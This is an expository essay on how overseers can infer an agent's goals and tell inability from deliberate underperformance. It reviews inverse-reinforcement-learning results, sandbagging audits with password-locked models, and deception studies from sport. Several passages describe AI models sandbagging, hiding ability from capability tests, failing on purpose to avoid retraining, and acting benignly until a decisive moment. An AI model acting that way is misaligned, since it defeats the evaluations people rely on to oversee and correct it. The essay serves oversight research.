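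Some absurd explanations of a person's behavior may be simpler than the true one. A realistic account has to specify how the person goes wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify such effects. The explanation that a person values doing exactly what they do needs little beyond a description of their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such explanations are among the simplest available when complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex, based on examples and the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

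### What ordinary assumptions add

People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree in their judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

The noisy-rational formula from the previous section makes an action more probable the higher its value Q, by an amount that depends on β. If we reverse the signs of both β and Q, every probability stays the same. An observer who requires β to be positive therefore rules out the anti-rational enemy by assumption, before seeing any moves. This assumption seems safe for a chess adviser, since it is hard to see how anyone could become a strong player while reliably defeating their own purposes.

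Other assumptions are less safe. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the cards. Alice is rational in either case, but her beliefs differ as well as her goals. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming, for instance, that she wants the same thing from one hand to the next.

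When such an assumption is wrong, the observer may confidently infer the wrong goal. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose rationally, but a person can miss a goal within their reach and still have wanted it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far an agent may depart from the standard assumptions before an observer who relies on them draws faulty conclusions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a very mild error in the assumptions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. Being slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts the future, or about where its actions lead, can be enough. These are worst cases, and many other small errors will do little harm. Every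 observer depends on assumptions of this kind, but one with domain skill is more likely to have them right.

### Choosing the tests

If the agent acts perfectly, an observer who can change its surroundings can learn much more than one who only watches. In Amin and Singh's grid, one new arrangement of walls reveals that the agent values *y*. Another shows that it prefers *y* to *x* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven, which helps the observer work out how much the agent values each.

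They also consider an experimenter who can rearrange the agent's world at will, and prove that this experimenter can recover the reward function as precisely as they like, up to the choice of units. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the situations and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. A single experiment covers all the pairs and eliminates half of the candidates for the situation the agent values most. After a few rounds only one is left. The experimenter finds the least valued situation in the same way.
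2. For each remaining situation, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and entering a lottery between the best and the worst situation. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of the best situation is 30 percent, the situation is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of situations and the desired precision. For 100 situations and a precision of one percent, we calculate that about 21 experiments would be enough, with seven to find the best situation, seven to find the worst, and seven to adjust the lotteries.

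This requires an agent that always acts optimally and an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere and see what the agent would do in every situation. Amin and Singh consider such power over an agent's surroundings unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls. Their simulated agent lived in a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error exceeded 5 points even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried. They prove that an experimenter who always picks the maze that should eliminate the most remaining reward functions needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

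An agent's occasional mistakes can help the observer, because their frequency shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent chooses better actions more often but not always, an observer can recover its reward function, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment with two different discount factors. The mouse from the previous section, three steps from the cheese on the left and five on the right, turned left 88 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, which is the difference in steps. A perfect mouse would always turn left, whether the difference was two steps or two hundred. But the observer has to know how careless the mouse is, because a mouse ten times as careless with a preference ten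 times as strong would turn left just as often.

Another difficulty is that the agent may know about the experiment. Amin and Singh's agent tries to do as well as possible within each environment, regardless of what the experimenter concludes. But the hostile adviser who is waiting for the tournament final cares about that conclusion, so the experimenter would have to stage a final that the adviser believes is real to expose it.

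### Predicting an agent after a change

The observer often can't run experiments and has to predict an agent's behavior in new conditions from its behavior in old ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict about an AI system that chooses the actions that are best according to its own model of the world. The observer sees the system's decisions and their results, but not its model.

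The argument starts by assuming grounding, which means that for each decision the AI could make, its model gives everything the observer records the same probabilities as the real environment does. This is plausible for an AI that has learned by trial and error in that environment. But grounding does not determine what the AI believes would happen if something in the environment changed.

In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we will call A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to be healthy. Treatment A works for 60 percent of patients and B for 40 percent. Blood pressure also matters. It is at a certain level in 40 percent of patients, and among these A works for everyone and B for half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Two different models fit all the earlier data:

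| | A works for | B works for | The AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug, under either model | 60% | 40% | A |
| With the drug, under one model | 80% | 20% | A |
| With the drug, under the other model | 40% | 80% | B |

Nobody can tell from the earlier data which of these models the AI has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can nevertheless exclude a decision. For an outcome that is either success or failure, and with no further information about the patient, their theorem reduces to a comparison of the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. The observer can exclude B if and only if

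P_A(z, success) > P_B(z, success) + 1 − P_B(z)

Here the condition *z* is the blood pressure level that the change imposes on everyone. P_A(z, success) is the share of patients on A who had that level anyway and became healthy. P_B(z) is the share of patients on B who had that level anyway. The observer knows how these patients fared, but the AI might believe anything about how the other patients would respond once the drug changes their blood pressure.

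In the worst case for A, the AI believes that A will fail for all the others, so it expects A to work for only 40 percent of patients. In the best case for B, it expects B to work for half of the original 40 percent and all the others, or 80 percent of patients. The AI's preference gap for A over B, meaning how much better it expects A to do, could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Similarly, the AI might expect B to work for only 20 percent and A for 100 percent, so the gap for B over A could be as low as −0.8. The observer can exclude a treatment only if the other's lowest possible gap over it is above zero. Both lowest gaps are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment.

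Whether the observer can predict the AI's choice depends on how familiar the new conditions are. If the treatments worked equally well for patients at that blood pressure, but more than two thirds of patients had it from the start, the worst case for A would beat the best case for B, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B.

Bellot and colleagues also weaken their assumptions. The table shows the lowest possible preference gaps, where −1 means that the data reveal nothing.

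| What the observer assumes | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model matches the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's model is off by at most 0.1 (in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI knows that something will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's proxy relates to health, the gaps also fall to −1.

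Except in the proxy case, this observer knows the AI's goal from the start and is unsure only about its beliefs. Uncertainty about beliefs also makes it harder for an observer to infer an unknown goal. If the AI switches to treatment B when patients start taking the drug, it may have been pursuing something other than their health all along, or it may believe that B now works better.

Behavior cannot reveal some intentions even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own model, a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that any observed behavior is compatible with this intention, so an observer can never conclude from behavior alone that the AI intends to be unfair.

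### How precisely can anyone name a goal?

So far we have assumed that the agent has one definite goal, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is often unclear which goal to write down. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in under an hour. A player who wins quickly and by a wide margin fits all three descriptions, and an observer can always add another condition to a goal. Even a simple goal can be vague. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to some.

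An overseer can ignore most of these distinctions unless the goals call for different actions, for example when a quick win requires a risky attack and a slow win is nearly certain.

### Choosing from a short list

An overseer who only has to choose between a few candidate goals avoids much of this. They need one or a few situations in which the candidates call for different actions, and a way to recognize the difference. They don't need to know how much the agent values each of 100 situations, or in what units. If there are only two candidates, and the agent pursues its goal competently and doesn't know it is being watched, a single well-chosen test could be enough.

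The list does not help if the candidate goals call for the same behavior in every situation the overseer can observe, as with the adviser who is waiting for the final. It also adds assumptions, since an overseer who lists only a competent friend and a competent enemy rules out the anti-rational enemy and the adviser who doesn't care who wins. That is usually reasonable, but if the agent's real goal is missing, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the listed goals.

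We can see how this goes wrong with the invented figures from the previous section, in which players lose 30 percent of games with a friendly adviser and 80 percent with a hostile one. Suppose the adviser is in fact paid by the hour and only wants long games, and that its players lose half the time. After 20 wins and 20 losses, a novice who started at even odds and considered only friends and enemies would calculate:

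(0.7/0.2)²⁰ × (0.3/0.8)²⁰ ≈ 230

The novice would put the odds at about 230 to 1 that the adviser is friendly. A friend is indeed a much better explanation than an enemy, but neither is a good one. With a friendly adviser, a player should lose about 12 games in 40 and has less than a one percent chance of losing 20 or more. A novice who checks how likely the losses are, as well as the odds, can notice that the list is missing an explanation, without understanding any of the adviser's moves.

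## Can an overseer tell inability from the pursuit of another goal?

The novice could notice too many losses because they knew how often players lose with a friendly adviser. In most work, an overseer has no such figure. When an AI system fails to prove a theorem, the overseer may not know whether a system that was trying to prove it would have succeeded in an afternoon or never. The system could have tried and found the theorem too hard, or it could have been pursuing another goal.

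### "Can" and "try"

The psychologist Fritz Heider described this ambiguity in his 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. He studied what he called naive psychology, the unstated principles by which people make sense of one another. *The discovery of common-sense psychology* quotes him as saying that these principles explain behavior "regardless of whether" they "prove valid." *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation* (Weiner and Kukla, 1970) reports his view that a person reaches a goal only if they can and they try. Luck aside, success therefore shows both ability and effort, while failure shows only that at least one was lacking. Later psychologists listed ability, effort, task difficulty and luck as the causes people usually name for success or failure.

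We can use invented numbers to see how much difficulty matters. Suppose an unwilling agent always fails. If the task is easy and a willing agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, three failures in a row multiply the odds that the agent is unwilling by 8,000. If the task is hard and a willing agent succeeds only 10 percent of the time, they multiply the odds by 1.4. An overseer who thinks the task is equally likely to be easy or hard has to average over the two cases:

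1 / (½ × 0.05³ + ½ × 0.9³) ≈ 2.7

This is much closer to the figure for the hard task, because the failures are almost as likely if the task is hard as if the agent is unwilling. Even ten failures in a row would multiply this overseer's odds that the agent is unwilling by less than six.

The everyday idea of doing something intentionally also involves ability. In the first of their 1997 studies, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people share an understanding of intentional action and apply it consistently, as Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*. When asked for a definition, people mentioned a desire for the outcome, a belief about what the action would lead to, an intention to act, and awareness of what one is doing. When they judged actual cases, they also required skill. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye with a lucky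 dart wanted to hit it, but most people wouldn't say the beginner hit it intentionally.

An overseer who accuses an agent of sabotage is also making a claim about its ability. A chess adviser that recommends a losing move has sabotaged the game only if it could tell that the move was losing. Trying to do something requires less ability, since a beginner can aim at the bull's-eye and miss.

People seem to require less skill before calling an act intentional if the act is bad enough. In later experiments by Knobe and others, people tended to say that someone had killed intentionally even if the fatal shot was lucky. One proposed explanation is that people are thinking of pulling the trigger, which takes hardly any skill. An overseer who judges AI agents in the same way might be too quick to see a motive behind their most harmful mistakes.

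### What a failed attempt reveals

Observers can sometimes tell what a person was trying to do even when the attempt failed. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five toys he had built for the study, so that no child could have seen them before. Each toy had a target act, such as pulling a dumbbell apart or hanging a loop on a prong. Ten children watched an adult perform the acts. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times, because his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the loop fell beside the prong. He showed no disappointment when he failed.

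The children who had seen only failures performed the target act in 80 percent of trials, compared with 76 percent for those who had seen it succeed. The figures were 20 and 24 percent for children who had watched the adult handle the toys in some other way or not at all. In a second experiment with 60 children, half saw a person's hand slip off the dumbbell and half saw a machine with pincers make the same movements. Of those who had watched the person, 60 percent then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who had watched the machine.

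With one of the toys, the children had to fit a plastic square over a peg, and about half failed whether or not they had seen the adult succeed. Meltzoff attributed the failures to clumsiness. If he was right, some of these children understood what the adult was trying to do but couldn't do it themselves.

However, the adult was pretending. He could have pulled the dumbbell apart, and his real aim was to look as if he were trying. The children's behavior fits the goal he was acting out, which was the natural one to infer if they took his failures as genuine. The experiment didn't test whether they could tell a genuine failure from a staged one.

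Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, question whether the children were recognizing intentions. A loop held close to a prong may suggest hanging it there, whatever the person holding it wants. In one of their conditions, infants saw the toys before and after the target act, while a screen hid what the experimenter did. In another, they saw the relevant parts placed next to each other. Within the 20 seconds allowed, these infants produced as many target acts as infants who had watched failed attempts. Meltzoff's machine is some evidence against this explanation, since it moved in the same way and few children produced the target act after watching it, though toddlers may be readier to copy people than machines. If Huang and colleagues are right, the children found the goal through their understanding of simple objects, and an overseer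 in an unfamiliar field has no such understanding.

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, separate the question of whether an agent has any goal from that of which goal it has. They answer the first by measuring efficiency. After each step, a planning program finds the shortest way from the starting point to the current situation. The score is the share of steps that took the agent farther from where it began. They assume that an agent without a goal would keep doubling back.

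An earlier paper, Bonchek Dokow, Kaminka and Domshlak's *Distinguishing Between Intentional and Unintentional Sequences of Actions*, applied this score to simplified versions of the toddler experiments:

| What the adult did | Dumbbell | Loop and prong |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| Tried and failed | 0.83 to 0.92 | 1 |
| Handled the toy in another way | 0.83 | 0.78 to 1 |
| Moved at random | 0.54 | 0.56 |

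Failed attempts look nearly as purposeful as successes, so an overseer could use a score like this to tell that an agent was pursuing some goal. But the loop that missed the prong got a perfect score because the adult had moved it along the shortest path to where it fell. Trying to hang the loop and missing therefore gets the same score as deliberately dropping it on the table.

Several failed attempts may reveal an agent's goal when one is not enough. Bonchek Dokow and colleagues mention a later experiment in which children who saw only one failed attempt did not reproduce the goal. When the loop falls once to the left of the prong, once to the right and once below it, the misses have the prong in common. An overseer could look for the same pattern in an agent's errors if they know enough about the task to tell in which direction each error went.

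### Comparing results with ability

A more direct approach is to measure what the agent can do and compare this with what it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-effort result − random result)

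The random result is what an agent would get by choosing actions at random, and the full-effort result is the best it could expect given its abilities. Suppose random choices produce towers 15 centimeters high on average, and a model could build towers of 17 centimeters if it used all its ability but actually builds towers of 16. Its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

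The hard part is finding the full-effort result. In the simplest experiment, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first gave the model the easier job of reporting one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. They used the average height of the simulated towers as the full-effort result.

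In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements it could think of, how well it could evaluate them, and whether it could pick the best. They also had it build the towers in a world where a fifth of its actions went wrong and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those involving measurement. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. The length of text the models had to track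 did not explain the difference. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of the full-effort result.

A low score means that the model left some of its ability unused, but there are many possible reasons. Its developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. It may also have failed to see how the steps fit together, although the researchers found from the records that the models nearly always had the right idea. A high score can also mislead, because the method assumes that a model does its best on the small tests. A model that hid its ability there would lower its own full-effort result, and could then score 1 while holding back everywhere.

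An overseer who could not build the towers could still do some of this, since grading the single-block test takes only a ruler and anyone can count measurements. The same comparison is possible in less familiar work. If an agent checks its figures five times when checking is the whole job, but only once in the middle of a long report, it could evidently have checked the report's figures more than it did.

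The rest requires domain skill. Someone has to know how the job divides into parts, whether those parts cover all the abilities it needs, and how an error in one part affects the result. Everitt and colleagues could simulate a full-effort builder because they understood everything about the blocks, but nobody could easily do this for the design of a new drug. An overseer also needs some way to grade the final result, because an agent that checks less may still have checked enough. Everitt and colleagues ruled this out by observing that most models did not arrange the blocks in the best way.

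### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues knew the best result in their grid experiment, but not why the model picked up a key in 17 percent of runs when there was no door to unlock. The cause might have been a goal, a distraction or an error.

A model with a strong goal of getting the key would presumably have fetched it more often, and this one still reached its target in 99 percent of runs. In another grid, the researchers provided two equally short routes and placed a useless key on one of them, so collecting it required no detour. The model picked it up in 67 percent of runs, compared with the half we might expect from an agent indifferent to the key. Such an agent could still favor one route for an unrelated reason, but the result fits a weak pull toward the key that matters mainly when the options are otherwise equal.

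Arghal and colleagues suspect that a habit learned from games sometimes overrode the instructions, in which case the key was a distraction. The model reached its target in 71 percent of runs with the key in the grid and 76 percent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Another possibility is that the model sometimes wrongly inferred that it would need a key, since the instructions explained what keys and doors do.

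Further experiments could separate these explanations. An agent that wants keys should accept a longer detour to get one. If it expects a door, it should lose interest when told there is no door. If the word "key" distracts it, an object with a meaningless name should attract it less. An overseer could run these tests by counting how often the agent collects the object, even if they couldn't find the shortest route through the grid themselves, but they would need to know the rules well enough to see that the key is useless.

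The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. In many of its failures, the model may therefore still have been heading for the target, but with a mistaken picture of the grid.

### An audit for hidden ability

Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is a particular concern when developers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, because a system that hides such an ability may reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging. The contest resembled earlier audits in which investigators searched a model for a goal its trainers had implanted. Most of the researchers worked at the British government's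 AI Security Institute.

One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the input contained a password, which let the team prove that the models had the ability. The other three were benign, though some had quirks such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team had to use tests of general reasoning, programming, computer security, advanced science and tic-tac-toe to work out which models were benign.

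The investigators weren't allowed to find out which public models the five came from, because that would have shown them how well each should perform. They could compare the five only with a weaker model they knew to be honest. This put them in much the same position as an overseer who sees an agent's results but doesn't know its ability.

They had three families of methods:

- Methods that rely only on what a model writes. The investigators read records of the tests, had other AI systems read them, asked the models follow-up questions, and tried prompts meant to draw out a better performance or a confession.
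- Methods that examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception.
- Methods that train a model further, for example on correct solutions, to see whether its performance jumps.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 hours between them and were not allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to use training in the second phase, they got two right. Random guessing would have gotten two or three right. The table shows how confident the investigators were that each model was sandbagging.

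| Model | What it really did | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the investigators recommended deploying only Cedar. They had relied mainly on what the models wrote, an approach that had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models. This time, the sandbagging models' writing contained no obvious hints of sandbagging, while the benign models' quirks looked suspicious. Methods that examined internal activity gave better indications and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators did not trust them enough to act on them.

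Some false alarms came from wrong expectations about ability. Yew was a small model that appeared larger than it was, so its poor results looked deliberate. In tic-tac-toe, the weak comparison model scored 97 percent, better than some much larger models, so honest players looked as if they were losing on purpose. The investigators knew how to play tic-tac-toe but didn't know how hard it is for a language model.

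Training on the test itself worked best, and a single correct solution restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Training on a different kind of test could fail when a model underperformed only on certain tasks. But a correct solution sometimes improved the benign models too, because a model that isn't sandbagging can also learn from an example. Training therefore removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the investigators would probably have identified Oak as sandbagging and Yew as benign, but that some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

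The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues for detection as well, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that this kind of training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where a perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. An overseer without domain skill would need to get the correct solution from elsewhere, as in the audit, where a stronger AI model supplied it.

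The audit covered few models, and both sandbagging models in the main contest had the same origin. Their trainers had also built in the underperformance directly. A model that chose to sandbag could be easier to catch, because it might have to reason about sandbagging, or harder to catch, because it might adapt to the investigation. Even a correct verdict would have shown only that Cedar could do better. Cedar held back because of its training and, as far as anyone knows, had no further purpose.

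### Keeping the difficulty fixed

Psychologists can test for feigned memory loss without knowing how able the person is. They ask questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, and has only about a one in 25,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer right out of 100. A person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. The examiner needs a list of correct answers but no other skill in the subject. However, few people who feign memory loss score that low.

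*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score in any subject was 15.6 percent, above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third did worse mainly because it kept choosing the same two answer positions, whether or not they were correct.

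When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer, the two models that hadn't followed his request to underperform scored well below chance in most subjects, in one case at 2.4 percent. They could avoid the right answers, but evidently hadn't treated the request to underperform as a request to do so. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), considers a preference for certain answer positions as a warning sign, but notes that a sufficiently sophisticated model might not show it.

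Asking a model whether it sandbags seems to be a poor test, because an overseer who took a confession as proof would accuse many honest models. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports ordinary models' answers to 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, the public model from which Cedar and Oak came, gave three false confessions, including one that its trainers had taught it to underperform strategically on certain tests. A smaller related model gave six false confessions.

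Because a model's true ability may be unknown, *Propensities Please* (2026) instead tests whether a model would sandbag if it had a reason to. While working on data-analysis problems, the model learns that it has solved ten so far and that models that solve more than ten must undergo further training that will significantly reduce their abilities. It can avoid this training only by doing badly on the next problem.

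An overseer could give a model the same problems with and without such a threat, using an answer key if it could not solve them itself. Because the problems are equally hard both times, a clear drop in the score under the threat would suggest that the threat caused it. The drop would also be evidence of a particular goal, since a model that wants to avoid the training has a reason to fail and one that cares only about solving problems does not. But a model that does equally well both times may not believe the threat.

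## Do people need experience of a task to see through a feigned intention?

An agent that sandbags has to make its failures look genuine, much as the adult in Meltzoff's experiment had to look as if he couldn't pull the dumbbell apart. Psychologists and sports scientists have tested how well people see through such pretenses, usually by comparing observers who have experience of an activity with observers who don't. The researchers usually give observers two possibilities to choose from, such as a real throw and a fake one, which is easier than having to think of the possibilities themselves.

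### Pretending that a box is heavy

Runeson and Frykholm (1983), in *Kinematic specification of dynamics as an informational basis for person-and-action perception*, questioned the common belief that people can easily fake what their movements convey. They filmed actors lifting boxes of 6.5, 11 and 19 kilograms onto a table without knowing the weight beforehand. The same actors then lifted a 4-kilogram box and tried to make it look as heavy as one of the others. Untrained observers saw only points of light at the actors' main joints and had to say which lifts were fake.

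*Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, a review by Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), reports that the observers were very good at this, especially when the actors overdid the pretense. Runeson and Frykholm explain this by the mechanics of lifting. Someone who lifts a heavy box has to keep their balance while the load pulls on them, and this shapes the movement of the whole body. An actor with a light box has to invent all those adjustments at once.

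Raffan and colleagues take the result as a sign that people can detect deception without experience of performing or watching the task. But nearly every adult has lifted boxes and seen others do it, so the observers had the skill the task requires without any special training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary observers can see through a pretense when the task is an ordinary one.

### The rugby side-step

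A rugby player running at a defender may feint one way and then go the other. Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006), in *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement*, showed videos of such runs to 14 skilled players and 14 novices. The videos stopped before the runner's final direction was clear, and participants had to predict it.

The novices predicted about as well as the skilled players when the runner did not fake, but they did worse when the runner did. The skilled players did equally well in both cases. The researchers suggested that a lifetime of seeing people move had prepared the novices for the honest runs. If that is right, an overseer who can tell what honest agents intend might still fail to notice a dishonest one.

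Both groups felt surer of their answers when the runner was faking, so confidence was a poor warning sign. Raffan and colleagues describe a later experiment on soccer penalty kicks by Smeeton and Williams, in which less skilled observers were again more confident about deceptive kicks than about ordinary ones. Fakes usually exaggerate some part of a movement, and the exaggeration seems to make inexperienced observers feel that they have understood the movement.

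When Mori and Shimada repeated the rugby experiment, the fakes misled skilled players too, though less than they misled novices. This is the more common result. Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt (2017), in *How to Trick Your Opponent*, reviewed 24 articles on deception in sport and found 16 studies, in sports from cricket to martial arts, in which experts did better than novices. In most of those studies, fakes made both groups less accurate.

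In *Detecting Deception in Movement*, Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012) examined which cues experts use to see through a feint. A runner who means to go left can turn the shoulders and plant a foot to the right, but must keep the body's center of mass from moving far to the right, or it will be too late to turn. The center of mass is therefore a more reliable sign of the runner's true direction than the shoulders or foot. The researchers put 14 professional rugby players and 14 people who had never played into a virtual stadium, where they faced an attacker animated from recordings of real duels. The professionals' judgments followed the center of mass, while the novices' followed the shoulders and foot.

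In a second experiment, participants could move to intercept the attacker. The professionals waited longer before moving and made fewer errors. *Earlier detection facilitates skilled responses to deceptive actions* (Warren-West, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) links skilled players' better responses to noticing the fake sooner, so experts may recognize a trick earlier and still move later.

The runner's center of mass works like a landmark in plan recognition, since the runner has to move it toward the real destination even while using the rest of the body to feign another. The novices could see it as well as the professionals could, but they didn't know to watch it.

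A runner can also withhold information rather than give false information. Raffan and colleagues call the first disguise and the second deceit. In a study of tennis strokes that they describe, skilled players lost part of their advantage when the opponent disguised the stroke until late. Skill is of little use while there is nothing to see, and a grandmaster has the same problem when watching the adviser who behaves perfectly until the final.

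Raffan and colleagues count an action as deceptive only if the person means to mislead. They mention the tennis champion Pete Sampras, whose serve was notoriously hard to read. As a junior, he reportedly practiced with a coach who called out the direction only after the serve had begun. Years later, he probably wasn't trying to hide anything when he served. A penalty taker who stumbles may also send the goalkeeper the wrong way by accident. An observer who has been misled therefore can't assume that anyone meant to mislead them.

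### Doing or watching?

Skilled players have both performed the movements and watched them thousands of times. It matters a lot to an overseer which of these helps, because someone who will never be able to do an agent's work may still be able to watch much of it.

The influential theory of common coding holds that the brain uses the same representations to perform an action and to perceive it. If so, learning to do something should make a person better at reading others who do it. Some evidence from brain research supports the theory. In *Action simulation plays a critical role in deceptive action recognition*, Tidoni, Borgomaneri and colleagues (2013) temporarily disrupted an area at the front of the brain that helps simulate movements. People became worse at recognizing deceptive movements, but not at an equally hard spatial task.

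Handball goalkeepers face many penalty throws but rarely take one, so testing them helps separate the effects of watching and doing. Cañal-Bruland and Schmidt (2009), in *Response bias in judging deceptive movements*, showed videos of penalty takers to 25 skilled goalkeepers, 50 skilled field players and 50 novices, who had to say whether the player was really throwing or only pretending to. The goalkeepers were as good as the field players at telling the two apart, and both groups were better than the novices. Experience of watching therefore seems to be enough, unless the goalkeepers had thrown more penalties than the researchers assumed.

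A follow-up study with 19 goalkeepers, 26 field players and 20 novices varied the camera angle. If goalkeepers rely on what they have seen, they should do best from the front, where they always stand, whereas experience of throwing should help from any angle. All three groups recognized fakes more easily from the front, but the goalkeepers gained no more from that view than the field players did. Güldenpenning and colleagues conclude that neither kind of experience explains the experts' advantage by itself.

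These comparisons have a common weakness, which is that people who become good goalkeepers may have been unusually observant to begin with. Training experiments avoid it by deciding who gets the experience, and their results are mixed:

- Sixteen novices watched two 25-minute training videos on beach volleyball and became no better at recognizing disguised attacks.
- Fourteen skilled handball goalkeepers had seven video sessions of 20 minutes each and improved at predicting throws, while goalkeepers who watched other videos or none did not. *Perceptual training effects on anticipation of direct and deceptive 7-m throws* adds that they improved less on deceptive throws than on direct ones.
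- In a badminton study, Ryu, Abernethy and colleagues (2018), *The Perception of Deceptive Information Can Be Enhanced by Training*, 36 novices trained for about two hours over three days. They predicted where each shot would land and then saw where it went. Those who had trained on blurred videos became better at predicting deceptive shots than those who had trained on normal ones, and the difference was still there a week later.

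The volleyball novices had less than half as much training as the other two groups, so their failure is weak evidence about what longer watching could do. The badminton result is more encouraging for an overseer, because the novices got better at seeing through tricks after training only on honest shots. Blurring presumably helped because it removed details that a player can easily fake, such as facial expressions and gaze direction, and left the broad movement of the body. Such details may distract experts too, since *Falling for a fake*, another badminton study, found that experts anticipated less accurately when the display emphasized them instead of movement.

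Other experiments suggest that doing a task helps people read an actor's body more than watching it does. Urgesi, Savonitto and colleagues (2012), in *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball*, asked people to predict where a serve would go. Players and keen supporters both did better than novices when they saw the start of the ball's flight, but only the players could predict the serve from the server's body. The researchers then had some adolescents practice the serve and others watch it. Practice improved predictions from the body, while watching improved only predictions from the ball.

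Ridderinkhof, Snoek and colleagues (2022), in *Action Intentions, Predictive Processing, and Mind Reading*, studied 51 football goalkeepers who had hardly ever taken penalties. One group spent 20 minutes taking them, another spent the time trying to stop them, and a third did unrelated exercises. Before and after, the goalkeepers watched videos that stopped as the kicker's foot touched the ball, and picked the quarter of the goal they thought the ball was heading for. They were right about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. Scores rose by 4.5 percentage points in the group that took penalties and by 3.4 in the group that tried to stop them, but the difference between these gains could be chance. The third group did not improve.

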